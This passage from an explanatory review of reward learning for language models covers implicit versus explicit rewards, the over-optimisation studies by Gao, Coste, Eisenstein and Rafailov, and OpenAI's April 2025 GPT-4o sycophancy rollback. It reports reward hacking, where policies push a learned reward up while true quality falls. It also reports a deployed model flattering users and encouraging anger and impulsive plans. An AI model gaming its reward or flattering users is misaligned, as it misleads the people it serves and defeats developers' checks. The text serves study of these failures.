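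Their explanation follows from the two formulas. An explicit reward depends on h(x, y), which summarises the whole answer, so raising the score of "certainly" also raises that of "of course" if the network represents them similarly. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the preferred answer, which need not raise the reward of another wording and can even lower it. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one-token answers and a fixed representation of the prompt, an implicit reward does no better than chance on tokens absent from training, while an explicit reward can rank them correctly if the pretrained representation arranges them well.

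This result is also relevant to demonstrations, because Li and colleagues' IRL method, in the version they used for Zephyr, defines its reward by the same log-ratio. It is not known whether that reward also fails on paraphrases. If it does, comparing an implicit reward from demonstrations with an explicit reward from rankings would partly measure the form of the reward rather than the kind of data.

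### When the model optimises the reward too far

Reward misidentification also occurs in language models, where researchers often study it as *over-optimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" standard, because human judgements of every new answer would have been too expensive. The 6-billion-parameter model labelled comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised answers for the smaller models and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

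Up to a point, both scores rose. After that, the learned reward kept rising while the true one fell. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the new policy's answers and the original model's. The true score followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

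where R is the gain over the original model. The first curve is for choosing the best of n answers and the second for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β, which differ between the two, depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25 and falls back to zero at d = 5. The divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 16, as Fanconi and colleagues did, gives d = 1.4, well before the peak. Success at choosing from a few answers is therefore weak evidence of how a reward will perform under long training.

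In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original policy did not raise the peak and had about the same effect as stopping training early. These results support the earlier objection that distance from the original policy is a poor substitute for uncertainty about the reward.

Later studies looked for a better safeguard in ensembles of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and took the lowest of their scores for each answer, a practical version of the pessimistic learner in the proofs. In a similar set-up with a synthetic standard, this nearly eliminated the decline when choosing the best of n answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it, because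 all the members sometimes overrated the same kinds of answer. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in their final training, presumably because they shared fewer errors.

The problem also occurs without an explicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, saw the same rise and fall with DPO and related methods, sometimes before the first pass through the training data was complete. The problem also affects rewards learned from demonstrations, as shown by the R-AIRL runs in which the reward rose but the number of correct answers did not. No study has yet measured these curves for rewards learned from demonstrations and from comparisons under the same conditions.

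### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

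The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release was specifically for sycophancy.

The case shows that a reward based on people's immediate approval can move a model towards behaviour that its developer does not want, and that tests based on the same kind of approval can miss it. It is weak evidence about rankings, because a thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, and the users who click it are not a random sample. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no experiment separating their effects. The signal that had held sycophancy back was itself a learned or designed reward, so the case does not compare rewards with a safer alternative. Nobody trained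 a version of the same model on a reward inferred from expert answers. Such a model might have been less sycophantic if the experts were willing to disagree with users, or it might have failed in another way.
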